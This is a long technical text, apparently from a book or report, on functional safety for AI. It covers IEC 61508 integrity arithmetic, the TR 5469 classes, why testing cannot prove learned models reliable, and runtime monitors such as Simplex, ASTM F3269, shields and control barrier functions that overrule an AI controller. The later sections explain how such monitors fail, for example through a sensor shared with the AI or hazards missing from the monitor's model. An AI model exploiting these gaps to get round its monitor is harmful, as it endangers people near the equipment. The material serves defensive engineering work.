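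Part 6 includes scoring tables that engineers use to estimate β for sensors, logic units and valves. IEC's 2025 draft of Part 6 describes the method as one for hardware-related common-cause failures. The method leaves out systematic faults that both channels share, such as a wrong temperature limit.

### Failures without a rate

This arithmetic covers only random hardware failures. IEC's draft of Part 1 states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A manufacturer that meets all the standard's requirements, including those on systematic faults, may still claim the full numerical target for a safety function. IEC says it based those requirements on practical experience and judgement in industry.

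A "SIL 3" label combines a calculation about hardware with a convention about everything else. The convention is reasonable for valves and conventional programs because industry has decades of experience with them. It is much weaker for a new kind of software, because nobody yet knows which development methods keep its errors rare enough.

Some engineers try to quantify part of the gap. The *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, has a separate term for "test independent failures", which routine testing doesn't reveal. A total that includes this term is more complete, but its accuracy depends on how well those failures are estimated.

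IEC 61508 itself relies on four kinds of control.

Parts 2 and 3 of IEC 61508 tabulate techniques for each stage of development and recommend them more strongly at higher SILs. For software requirements, for example, the 2010 edition makes no recommendation about formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) at SIL 1, recommends them at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at SIL 4. Part 6 gives two worked examples of a complete selection of software techniques, one for a SIL 2 system and one for a SIL 3 system.

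Each device or piece of software gets a **systematic capability** grade, from SC 1 to SC 4, for how well its development guards against systematic faults. Engineers normally can't claim a SIL for a safety function above the lowest grade among its elements. Under the 2010 edition, they may combine two SC 2 elements to reach SC 3 if the two are sufficiently independent, which two copies of the same program would not be.

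**Limits on hardware architecture.** A good calculated probability isn't enough if the design depends too heavily on one part. The limit depends on how many faults the hardware can tolerate and on its safe failure fraction, the share of its failures that are either harmless or detected by its own diagnostics. IEC 61508 is stricter with "type B" elements, whose behaviour under fault nobody can fully define. Anything with a microprocessor usually belongs to this type. These are the highest SILs that the 2010 edition allows for type B:

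| Safe failure fraction | Tolerates no fault | Tolerates one fault | Tolerates two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | Not allowed | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

Suppose the reactor's temperature sensor contains a microprocessor and has a safe failure fraction of 80%. The single channel achieved 4.4 × 10⁻³, which is good enough for SIL 2, but the table limits a single sensor of this kind to SIL 1. The engineers would have to add a second sensor, buy one with better diagnostics, or use an alternative route in the standard based on reliability data from the field. The safe failure fraction is a crude measure because a manufacturer can raise it by adding parts that fail harmlessly, without removing any dangerous failures.

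**Independent assessment.** Someone outside the project must judge whether the work has achieved functional safety. For the design of a SIL 1 function, the 2010 edition allows the assessor to be an independent person from the same department. SIL 4 requires an independent organization. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the required level of independence depends partly on the design, and a more complex or novel design may need a more independent assessor.

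IEC 61508 has no general rule that equipment should fail safe, unlike AARM, which bans failing open. According to the 1997 draft, fail-safe design may be valuable where failure modes are well defined and complexity is fairly low, but the standard must also cover much more complex systems. The 2025 draft permits fail-safe designs that meet its other requirements.

### Validation, operation and changes

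Engineers plan the validation before they build the equipment, so they can't choose acceptance criteria to suit the result. During development, verification checks that each phase has delivered what it was supposed to. Validation comes after installation and tests the complete safety function against its requirements. At the reactor, a team might feed a simulated high temperature into the sensor circuit, time the valve, and check whether the flow stops.

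The target also depends on assumptions that the operator has to keep checking. If the cooling turns out to fail every two years instead of every ten, the permitted probability of failure drops from 5 × 10⁻³ to 1 × 10⁻³. The single channel's probability of failure would then be more than four times the permitted value, even though the channel itself had not changed.

Checking λ itself is harder, because a valve that fails once in 114 years will probably not fail during the time its owner can observe it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, an operator needs about 3 million hours of operation without a failure, or 342 valve-years. A company with 100 valves could collect that in about three and a half years, if the valves share a design and work in similar conditions. The final draft of Part 6 adds guidance on this kind of estimate, according to IEC (2026).

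A change to the equipment restarts part of the lifecycle. Engineers must work out how the proposed change would affect safety, return to the earliest phase it affects, and repeat the work from there. Raising the reactor's temperature limit, for instance, could reopen the hazard analysis. The draft of Part 2 (IEC, 2025) requires manufacturers to authorize and document each modification and to prevent unauthorized ones. They must also uniquely identify every item that matters for safety, including test plans and the tools used to build the software, and keep copies of each released design for as long as the system operates.

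### The third edition

Work on the third edition has been slow. Peter Ladkin, a safety specialist, announced the first committee draft to a mailing list in October 2022 and predicted that parts of it would make some people "very unhappy" (Ladkin, 2022, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*). National committees voted on a revised draft in spring 2025, and IEC registered the final draft of Part 2 for formal approval on 29 May 2026, according to IEC (2026).

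Voting on the final drafts of Parts 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026, and Genorma lists no result for any of them. The consultancy exida says publication is planned for late 2026 or early 2027.

The changes do not alter the basic method. For hardware, the main additions to Part 2 in IEC (2026) are requirements on common-cause failures and on the diagnostic functions that detect faults. Part 6 adds ways to estimate β for circuit boards and complex chips. A new Part 2-1 covers semiconductors in more than 100 pages, compared with the roughly 27 that exida counted in the whole 2010 edition.

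The changes affect software developers more. Part 3 now includes the rules for reusing existing software, which were previously in a separate technical specification, and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4, according to IEC (2026). It also adds requirements for regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that worked before, and for the tools developers use. Analysis of how the software could fail moves from the final assessment to the design of its architecture, when faults are cheaper to fix.

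Part 1 of the new edition has more detailed requirements on people's competence and clarifies how the standard applies to AI software and to security. It also sets minimum levels of independence for verification and validation, whereas the 2010 tables covered only the assessment. The new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function needs and the systematic capability that its parts have. This should make it harder to sell a "SIL 3 sensor" as if it gave the whole function SIL 3. The 2025 draft of Part 1 states that the standard does not provide a final SIL for a part of a safety function.

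## What evidence a learned model would need to carry a safety function

IEC 61508 lets a manufacturer claim a failure target for conventional software if its developers have followed the required methods. Many of those methods require a written specification of what the program should do and an assessor who can trace each requirement into the code. These conditions are much harder to meet with a trained model.

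### Training data as a specification

Suppose the reactor's feed valve must close above 180 °C. An engineer can find the line of code that makes the comparison, test it at 179 °C and 181 °C, and reasonably conclude that it also works at 250 °C. A neural network that recognises pedestrians has no such line. Its developers collect labelled images, and training adjusts the network's parameters until its outputs match the labels. The images therefore serve as part of the specification. If none of them shows a person pushing a bicycle at night, a requirement is missing, and a reviewer can't find the gap by reading the code.

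*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) found that the car industry's functional-safety standard did not address these features of machine learning. It recommended separate safety requirements for functions that nobody can fully specify, rather than a ban on them. It also recommended allowing machine learning only in individual components. A single model that turns camera images directly into steering commands leaves engineers without the stable hierarchy of parts that most of their safety techniques need.

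Testing also provides weaker evidence for a learned model. A simple network performs the same arithmetic on every image, so one test can execute every line of code and reveal almost nothing. A passed test is also poor evidence about similar inputs, because a little noise or a change in the light can alter the network's output, while the temperature comparison changes its result at only one point. An attacker can also search for changes that alter the network's output.

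Like a language model's bad decisions, the resulting errors are systematic but can look random, here because images from the road arrive in an unpredictable order. Software can therefore have a failure rate: if the inputs that cause mistakes arrive at a steady average rate, so do the mistakes. But that rate depends on the surroundings as well as the model, so a pedestrian detector could have a much higher failure rate in a Norwegian winter than in an Arizona summer.

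### TR 5469: uses, levels and classes

The main international document is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is India's adoption of the same text. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. It notes that mature functional-safety standards did not yet cover AI and that some explicitly forbade it. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, for instance, lists AI as a technique for correcting faults and advises against it at SIL 2 and above. Car makers also have their own AI document, ISO/PAS 8800, which the section on road vehicles covers.

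TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. The AI can be part of a safety function, like a network that triggers emergency braking. It can control equipment that a non-AI safety function protects, like the reactor AI whose mistakes a conventional feed-valve circuit has to catch. Engineers can also use AI to design safety functions.

An example scheme in TR 5469 divides these uses into six usage levels. The examples in the right-hand column are not from TR 5469.

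| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make the function's decisions automatically | A network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but can't make those decisions | A network that diagnoses a worn valve |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A model that writes the valve's control code |
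| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A model that helps to design a warning display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | An AI that chooses the reactor's set points |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour | An assistant that summarizes maintenance records on an isolated computer |

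Level C is easy to underestimate. In the earlier reactor example, the cooling failed once in ten years and the valve function was allowed to fail one time in 200. If an AI chose set points badly enough to cause a runaway every year, keeping the overall risk the same would mean allowing the valve function to fail only one time in 2,000. The target would rise from SIL 2 to SIL 3, even though the AI is not part of the safety function.

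The scheme also divides AI technology into three classes by how well engineers can verify it. Existing functional-safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II requires additional methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction, and engineers can identify them. No such methods are known for Class III.

A component can contain elements from different classes. The C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, but TR 5469 describes the deep-learning model itself as more likely to be Class II or III. Learning from data doesn't rule out Class I. If engineers can analyse the learned parameters and turn them into validated engineering knowledge, they can treat the result like conventional software.

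| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No suitable methods known in 2024 |
| Level D | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

At every level except D, the scheme assumes that the model stops learning before it enters service. A model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

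A general-purpose language model would probably be Class III at level A1, because its developers would first have to define which properties make its outputs safe and then find methods to verify them. It would still be in the "no suitable methods" box even if it only chose the reactor's set points and so affected how often the valve had to act. This is a strong reason to limit the set points so tightly that the AI can't affect the safety function. The next section describes ways to do that.

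For Class II, TR 5469 organizes the evidence around three stages: acquiring data, training the model, and producing outputs. For each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, then the methods, then the acceptance criteria. For a pedestrian detector, they might set a minimum number of night-time images of people with bicycles and a limit on how far accuracy may drop when they add noise. They must then argue that meeting all the criteria brings risk to an acceptable level, which is the hard part because the network can still miss people even when the data set meets every quota.

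Putting a person in charge doesn't necessarily help. In one of TR 5469's examples, a driver takes over from an automated car because it seems too cautious, not knowing there is black ice on the road. An explanation from the model could help such a driver, but TR 5469 warns that explanations can be clear and coherent but inaccurate or incomplete.

### The classes in the new IEC 61508

The 2025 drafts of IEC 61508's third edition adopt the three classes, calling them "software technology classes". In IEC's draft of Part 1, the standard applies to Class I software, and to Class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification still in development. The draft makes no such provision for Class III software. A note allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs software of any class, so a manufacturer could run a Class III model on a processor rated SIL 3, but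 the rating would provide no evidence about the model.

The draft of Part 3, on software, is worded differently. In it, IEC states that the standard applies to Class I, then adds "software technology class II and III" after a semicolon, without a verb. This could mean that the standard applies to all three classes, or it could be left over from a sentence that excluded Classes II and III. The cross-references don't match either. Part 1 refers to definitions 3.2.15 to 3.2.17 in Part 4, but definition 3.2.17 in IEC's draft of Part 4 concerns checks on the output of software tools.

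These look like editing mistakes, and the final drafts may have corrected them. IEC's summary of the final Part 1 mentions a clarification about AI but does not give the wording on classes. Anyone planning to use a Class II or III model should check the published text of both parts.

TS 22440 will have three parts. Part 1 contains requirements, which engineers are meant to use with their industry's functional-safety standard, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 gives guidance, and its proposal, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, describes a joint working group of AI and functional-safety specialists. Part 3 contains examples, and its entry, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, shows that the comment period on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

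A committee draft can still change a lot. If IEC 61508 comes out in early 2027 as expected, its rule for Class II software may depend on a specification that nobody can buy yet.

### Three thousand years of testing

A developer might hope to avoid these arguments by measuring the failure rate directly. Suppose a model has a constant rate of λ dangerous failures per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without one is e^(−λT). If testers see no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, every rate that would make this result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate is the one for which:

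e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ T ≈ 3/T

The model must run for 3 × 10⁷ hours without a dangerous failure to show a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the upper limit of the SIL 3 band for functions that act often or continuously. This would take one unit running day and night more than 3,400 years.

| Rate to show, per hour | Numerical band | Failure-free hours | One unit | 1,000 units |
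|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Below 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 3 × 10⁶ | 342 years | 4 months |
| Below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| Below 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,200 years | 34 years |

Even these figures are optimistic. A model with a true rate of 10⁻⁷ would have only a 5% chance of completing 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would need a true rate of about 3.5 × 10⁻⁹, nearly 30 times lower than the rate claimed. A single failure during the test raises the required test time to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours. If the developers correct the fault, they have new software, and strictly speaking the count of test hours restarts from zero.

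The calculation assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant rate, that the test hours represent real operation, that the software stays the same, and that testers notice every dangerous failure. For a learned model, the second assumption is probably the hardest to defend, because testing a robot for a million hours in the same tidy aisle provides very little evidence about how it would perform in a cluttered one.

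Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made the classic argument against relying on such tests in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They showed that the necessary testing becomes impractical at very low failure rates, and then considered two ways to reduce it. Extrapolating from the faults that developers had already found and fixed still required far too much testing. The other method was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by voting. This works well if the versions fail independently, but confirming independence at such low rates would also take an impractical amount of testing.

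As with the reactor's two channels, a small dependence between two versions makes them much more likely to fail together. If each version fails on one input in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in 100 million. If 1% of each version's failures also affect the other, both fail on about one in a million. Two networks trained on the same images might well share more than 1% of their failures.

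### Replies to Butler and Finelli

The argument is about conventional software, but it doesn't depend on how the software was written, so it applies equally to trained models. Several methods can reduce the amount of testing, but each has a weakness.

A fleet of a thousand robots could reach the SIL 3 figure for operating hours in 3.4 years, which is a realistic time for a big manufacturer. But the robots would have to run the same software throughout, and AI companies now release new models every few months. Something else would also have to keep people near the robots safe until the evidence was complete. Car makers have gone furthest in collecting this kind of evidence, and the section on road vehicles covers their mileage figures.

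Simulation is faster still. A thousand simulators running at 100 times real speed would cover 3 × 10⁷ hours in 12.5 days. They can also concentrate on rare events, such as a child running out from behind a van. However, the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulated world. If the simulator omits a condition that occurs in one real hour in a million, and the model fails dangerously in a tenth of those hours, the simulation misses 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, equal to the whole SIL 3 allowance.

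Engineers can also include their prior confidence in the design. A simple Bayesian model treats this confidence as T₀ hours of failure-free operation, and the 95% bound after T hours of failure-free testing becomes 3/(T₀ + T). With 300,000 hours of actual testing, a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour needs a T₀ of 29.7 million hours, so prior confidence would provide 99% of the evidence. Without any prior evidence, a system that has run for a year without failure has only an even chance of running for another year without one.

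IEC 61508 accepts good development methods in place of a measured software failure rate. This convention also relies on prior evidence, and trained models have no record comparable to that of conventional programs. Standards that could help build such a record are accumulating. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research, standards and regulation, cites a series of ISO/IEC documents on data quality for machine learning, as well as standards for the AI life cycle. Following them should make a model better, but nobody can yet say how many hours of failure-free operation compliance should count for.

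The most promising reply is to claim lower reliability for the model. Butler and Finelli's argument is strongest at extremely low failure rates, which some safety functions don't need. The target for the reactor's valve function, for instance, is only one failure in 200 demands. For failures per demand, the bound after n failure-free demands is about 3/n, so about 600 failure-free demands would be enough. Engineers could run a learned detector on 600 simulated runaways in an afternoon. They would still have to show that the simulations resembled real runaways and that the sensors and valve were good enough, but this is work a chemical engineer can do, whereas 3,400 years of testing is impractical.

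A developer can narrow the claim further by restricting the model's operating conditions or giving it only part of the safety function. If other protections provide most of the risk reduction and the model only has to catch nine runaways out of ten, 29 demands without a failure are enough for the statistical part of the argument.

### Why 96% success is not a safety figure

Suppose a humanoid robot picks and packs car parts on a production line with 96% success, and a language model controlling a simulated humanoid succeeds in 61 of 100 test episodes.

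These figures measure how often a robot finishes its task, but a safety engineer needs to know how often it does something dangerous. A robot that stops whenever somebody comes near will fail more tasks but hurt fewer people. Another could swing its arm past a worker's head in every episode and still get a perfect task-success score, as long as it packed each part correctly.

The units also differ, since the success rate is per task and the safety limit is per hour. If the car-parts robot handled one part a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean 2.4 failed tasks an hour. Most would presumably be dropped or misplaced parts. To stay below 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, no more than about one failed task in 24 million could be dangerous, even if every successful task were safe. Raising the success rate to 99.9% would relax this to one in 600,000. The success rate doesn't measure how many failed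 tasks are dangerous or whether the successful ones are safe.

The number of trials is also far too small. If the episodes were independent, the 61 successes are consistent with a true success rate from about 51% to 70%. Even if the model had succeeded in all 100, the upper bound on its failure rate under the 3/n rule would be 3% per episode.

Counting dangerous actions directly is a better starting point. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes measures such as the rate of unsafe actions over a whole sequence of steps and whether a person can interrupt the agent. It presents these measures as possible evidence for a functional-safety analysis under TR 5469 and states that the framework is not itself a safety standard.

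An unsafe-action rate at least measures the right kind of event. But if an agent completes 1,000 ten-minute test runs without an unsafe action, the 95% upper bound on its unsafe-action rate is 0.3% per run, or 0.018 per hour, which is 1,800 times the upper limit for SIL 1. Such a test could help a manufacturer choose between two models or find a dangerous habit before release. Supporting even the lowest SIL for a function that acts continuously would take about 1.8 million runs, all without an unsafe action and all representative of the place where the robot will work.

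## How an independent safety monitor bounds an AI controller

Engineers can let an unproven AI model control equipment if a separate, much simpler safety monitor can overrule it. The monitor checks whether the equipment could still reach a safe state after carrying out each command the AI proposes. If so, the command goes through. Otherwise the monitor changes the command or gives control to a fallback controller that engineers have verified by ordinary methods. Engineers then need the strictest evidence for the monitor and the fallback instead of the AI.

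Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that this protection doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to verify the protection again whenever that controller changes. This is a big advantage for a manufacturer whose AI supplier releases a new model every few months. But they warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with a monitor.

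A safety monitor resembles an action gate, but it has a model of the physical equipment and a fallback for when it rejects a command. A later section explains how to place an action gate for a language-model agent above a safety monitor.

### Simplex and recoverable states

The best-known version, Simplex, began as a way to upgrade feedback control and radar systems while they were running. Factories also needed safer upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose researchers had demonstrated a better process on a pilot line. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control program had shut down the whole process, and the technician who wrote the program had left.

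Three identical computers that vote on each command don't solve this problem. If the factory upgrades one, the other two outvote it. If it upgrades two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the third.

Simplex runs the new controller alongside a trusted one. The two may issue different commands as long as both keep the plant within its safety limits. The new controller can reach the equipment only through a trusted "safety unit", which can also have priority on the processor so that a runaway program can't use up the unit's computing time. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the running control software, adding any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. Sha generalized the idea in a 2001 paper, which Crenshaw (2008) summarizes as combining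 two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

The monitor needs a rule for when to switch to the fallback controller. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state "admissible" if it satisfies all the safety limits, and "recoverable" if the fallback can keep the system within those limits from then on. A state can be admissible but not recoverable because equipment has inertia. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 mph hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

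Suppose an AI is driving a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes can slow the car by 6 m/s², and the engineers want it to stop at least 5 m short. Stopping takes 20² ÷ (2 × 6) = 33.3 m, so the car can do this if it starts braking at least 38.3 m from the obstacle.

The monitor needs a little more room than that because the car can speed up between checks. If the monitor checks every 0.1 s and the car can accelerate by at most 3 m/s², the car could travel another 2.0 m before the next check and reach 20.3 m/s. It would then need 34.3 m to stop. The monitor should therefore take over and brake fully once the obstacle is closer than about 41.4 m. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* describes the general version of this rule, which shrinks the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the length of each time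 step.

The recoverable region is easy to calculate for this car but can be extremely difficult to calculate for a complex machine. Hobbs and colleagues describe two approaches. In the first, engineers calculate a region in advance, which makes the check fast but usually excludes many safe states. In the second, the monitor simulates the fallback before accepting each command, and rejects the command unless the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as stopped off the road. Simulation works better for complex machines and changing surroundings, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs.

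Simulation also lets engineers use fallback software that isn't fully verified. A neural network could propose escape routes while the monitor checks each one and stores the latest that passed. If the network fails to find a new route, the machine follows the stored one. Engineers then have to verify the monitor and its simulation instead. This is still being researched, and *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers describe the recoverable region still limits how well they can design the switching rule.

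### The aircraft standard, ASTM F3269

The standards body ASTM International has turned this architecture into numbered requirements for unmanned aircraft. Its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) applies when an aircraft contains a "complex function", meaning anything that hasn't gone through accepted aviation assurance methods. This could be a machine-learning autopilot or a computer originally made for cars. ASTM lists this edition as active.

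F3269 requires four trustworthy components around the complex function. An input manager checks incoming data, for instance by rejecting compass headings outside 0 to 360 degrees and comparing measurements with one another. A safety monitor watches the complex function's output, the aircraft's behaviour, or both. One or more recovery functions can take over, and a switch ensures that exactly one controller has command at any time.

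The designer sets two limits. When the aircraft crosses the inner limit, the trigger threshold, the monitor activates a recovery function. If the aircraft then crosses the outer limit, the run-time assurance system has failed. The gap between the limits must leave enough time to detect the problem, choose a recovery function, switch to it and complete the manoeuvre.

F3269 also requires designers to work out the conditions in which the protection applies. These are the conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work. For example, if a drone's monitor needs daylight and its emergency landing needs light wind, the system covers only daytime flights in light wind. The designer must ensure that the aircraft doesn't rely on the system in any other conditions.

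A separate safety assessment of the aircraft determines how much assurance the four components need. ASTM F3269 sets no failure rate for them, so a claim of compliance means little without that assessment. The 2021 edition also allows upgrades to the complex function after certification, with the aim of minimizing changes to the approval. This should make it easier to replace an AI model, although the safety monitor might have to override the new model more often than the old one.

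### Shielding

Hobbs and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers often call a monitor a shield, especially when it operates during training. In the usual form of shielding, engineers describe the machine and its surroundings as a finite set of states. A program then works out in advance which actions in each state leave a safe way to continue, and the shield blocks all the others.

For example, a robot might be moving along an aisle divided into cells at two cells per step, with three free cells ahead. At each step it can speed up by one cell per step, slow down by one or keep its speed, and it then moves at the new speed. If it speeds up, it will use all three free cells and then hit whatever is beyond them, because it can only slow to two cells per step on the next move. If it keeps its speed, it will have one free cell left, which is just enough to slow down and stop. The shield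 therefore blocks "speed up" and lets the model choose between the other two actions.

Shields are useful in reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and some errors would break the machine. However, a model trained behind a shield gets no data on what the blocked actions would have done. It may keep proposing them, so its owner should not assume that the shield can be removed after training.

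The number of states also grows quickly. With 1,000 positions for the robot, ten speeds and 1,000 positions for one person, the program has to consider 10 million states. A second person raises this to 10 billion.

### How hard must the car brake?

The Simplex monitor left the AI alone until the obstacle was 41.4 m away and then braked fully. A control barrier function can intervene more gradually. It is a function h of the equipment's state that is zero or positive in the safe region, and the controller must always satisfy:

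dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here α(h) is zero when h is zero and increases with h. The condition allows h to shrink quickly while the equipment is far from danger, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all at the boundary. A safety filter enforces the condition by choosing the permitted command closest to the one the AI proposed.

For the car, let d be the distance to the point 5 m short of the obstacle, and v the speed. A suitable h is the distance that would be left over after full braking:

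h = d − v²/(2 × 6)

If the car brakes at b m/s², then d shrinks at a rate of v, and v shrinks at a rate of b. With α(h) = h, measured per second, the condition becomes:

−v + vb/6 + h ≥ 0, so b ≥ 6 × (1 − h/v)

When the obstacle is 50 m away, d is 45 m and h is 45 − 33.3 = 11.7 m. The filter then requires braking of at least 6 × (1 − 11.7/20) = 2.5 m/s². It raises an AI proposal of 1 m/s² to 2.5 m/s² and leaves a proposal of 4 m/s² unchanged.

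| Distance to obstacle, at 20 m/s | h | What the filter requires |
|---|---|---|
| 65 m | 26.7 m | Acceleration of no more than 2.0 m/s² |
| 58.3 m | 20.0 m | No acceleration |
| 50 m | 11.7 m | Braking of at least 2.5 m/s² |
| 45 m | 6.7 m | Braking of at least 4.0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 1.7 m | Braking of at least 5.5 m/s² |
| 38.3 m | 0 | Full braking, 6.0 m/s² |

The same formula gives speed limits. When the obstacle is 50 m away, the car may maintain its speed if it is travelling at 18 m/s or less. Between 18 and 23.2 m/s it must brake, and above 23.2 m/s it can no longer stop 5 m short of the obstacle.

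The choice of α determines how cautious the filter is. If α(h) were half as large, the car at 50 m would have to brake at 4.25 m/s². If it were twice as large, the car would not have to brake yet but would need to brake harder later. Both choices keep the car safe in theory, and engineers would choose between them based on passengers' comfort, the traffic behind and how much they trust the brakes.

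A poor choice of h can also leave the filter unable to calculate how much braking is necessary. An engineer might try h = distance − 5 m because it seems a more natural measure of safety, but its rate of change is just −v, so braking doesn't appear in the condition. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) points out that such a function isn't a control barrier function.

### What engineers must prove

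The car's calculation assumes that the brakes respond immediately. If sensing, computing and building up brake pressure take half a second, the car covers 10 m in that time. The filter therefore has to treat an obstacle at 50 m as if it were at 40 m, which raises the required braking from 2.5 to 5.5 m/s². Engineers have to prove that the monitor detects danger early enough even with the longest delay, so F3269 requires designers to quantify delays from sensor input to the end of the recovery.

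Engineers also have to prove that the fallback is safe from every state in which the monitor can call it. On a wet road, the brakes might deliver only 4 m/s², and stopping from 20 m/s would take 50 m. With the obstacle 50 m away, the car would have to brake fully at once and would still use up the whole 5 m margin. A filter that still assumed 6 m/s² would command only 2.5 m/s² of braking. They can design for the worst road, which makes the car slow in good weather, or measure the grip, which adds another thing that can fail.

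Finally, the AI and the monitor must not fail together. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on one computer, an operating system crash could stop them both. Sha and colleagues also built a three-computer version in which two computers watch the one in charge and replace it within two sampling periods of a detectable violation. In their demonstration, an attacker with full administrator access to one computer could not degrade the control.

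The monitor and fallback together perform a safety function, so they need a reliability target. If the AI needs correcting more than once a year, the high-demand scale of IEC 61508 applies, and SIL 2 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. A short program that compares a measured distance with a formula could plausibly meet this target by conventional methods. This would be much harder if the distance came from a neural network processing camera images, because the monitor would then have the evidence problem described in the previous section. The section on road vehicles covers ASIL decomposition, the car industry's formal rules for dividing a safety requirement between redundant parts.

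A monitor can be simple when the AI only chooses set points. The chemical reactor's feed valve closes above 180 °C. A limiter might keep the AI's temperature set point between 150 and 160 °C, let it rise by at most 1 °C a minute, and return it to 150 °C if the cooling flow drops. If engineers can prove that no sequence of permitted set points makes a runaway more likely, the AI no longer affects how often the valve has to act. The valve's circuit, a safety instrumented system, stays separate from the AI and the limiter.

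### Shared information, unseen hazards and missing fallbacks

A monitor can apply its rule correctly and still choose the wrong action if its information is wrong. If the car's sensor reports 50 m when the obstacle is 38 m away, the filter requires 2.5 m/s² of braking, although even full braking would no longer preserve the 5 m margin. If the AI uses the same sensor, it probably won't brake harder either. More generally, as Or points out, a barrier condition can't determine whether the state estimate it uses is valid.

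The dependence can be less obvious. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter for robot arms that must identify the object the robot is going to pick up, since otherwise it would treat that object as an obstacle. The filter identifies it from the AI model's attention weights, which indicate which parts of an image the model is using, so it doesn't need a second model. But if the AI model attends to the wrong object, the filter may remove that object from its list of obstacles just as the robot reaches for it.

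A monitor also protects only against the hazards in its model. One that prevents an aircraft from hitting the ground won't prevent it from hitting another aircraft. Engineers can add a second monitor, but the two may then command incompatible manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and might therefore enter a no-fly zone to avoid the ground. A single integrated system could search for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but would cost more and take longer to develop.

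Some equipment has no simple safe state. A drone that can hover may be able to land and stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying. Its fallback might be to circle in clear air, which is safe only until the fuel runs low. An insulin pump can't pause for long, and a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. In these cases the monitor may only gain time, and engineers need to show what will happen before that time runs out.

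### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The strongest evidence from operational use comes from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The unproven controller here is a human pilot. Auto GCAS uses navigation data, a digital terrain map and a model of the aircraft to predict the path of a recovery manoeuvre. If that path would come too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

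Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 case in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. The F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor called "recover" three times over the radio. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the system with NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin. AFRL counted 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, most recently in July 2020. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The counts probably come from different dates. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. AFRL says the system can prevent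 98% of these accidents.

These saves are impressive, but we can't calculate a failure rate without also knowing how many crashes the system failed to prevent. Auto GCAS also solves a relatively easy problem, because the terrain is mapped and doesn't move, and one manoeuvre works in most situations.

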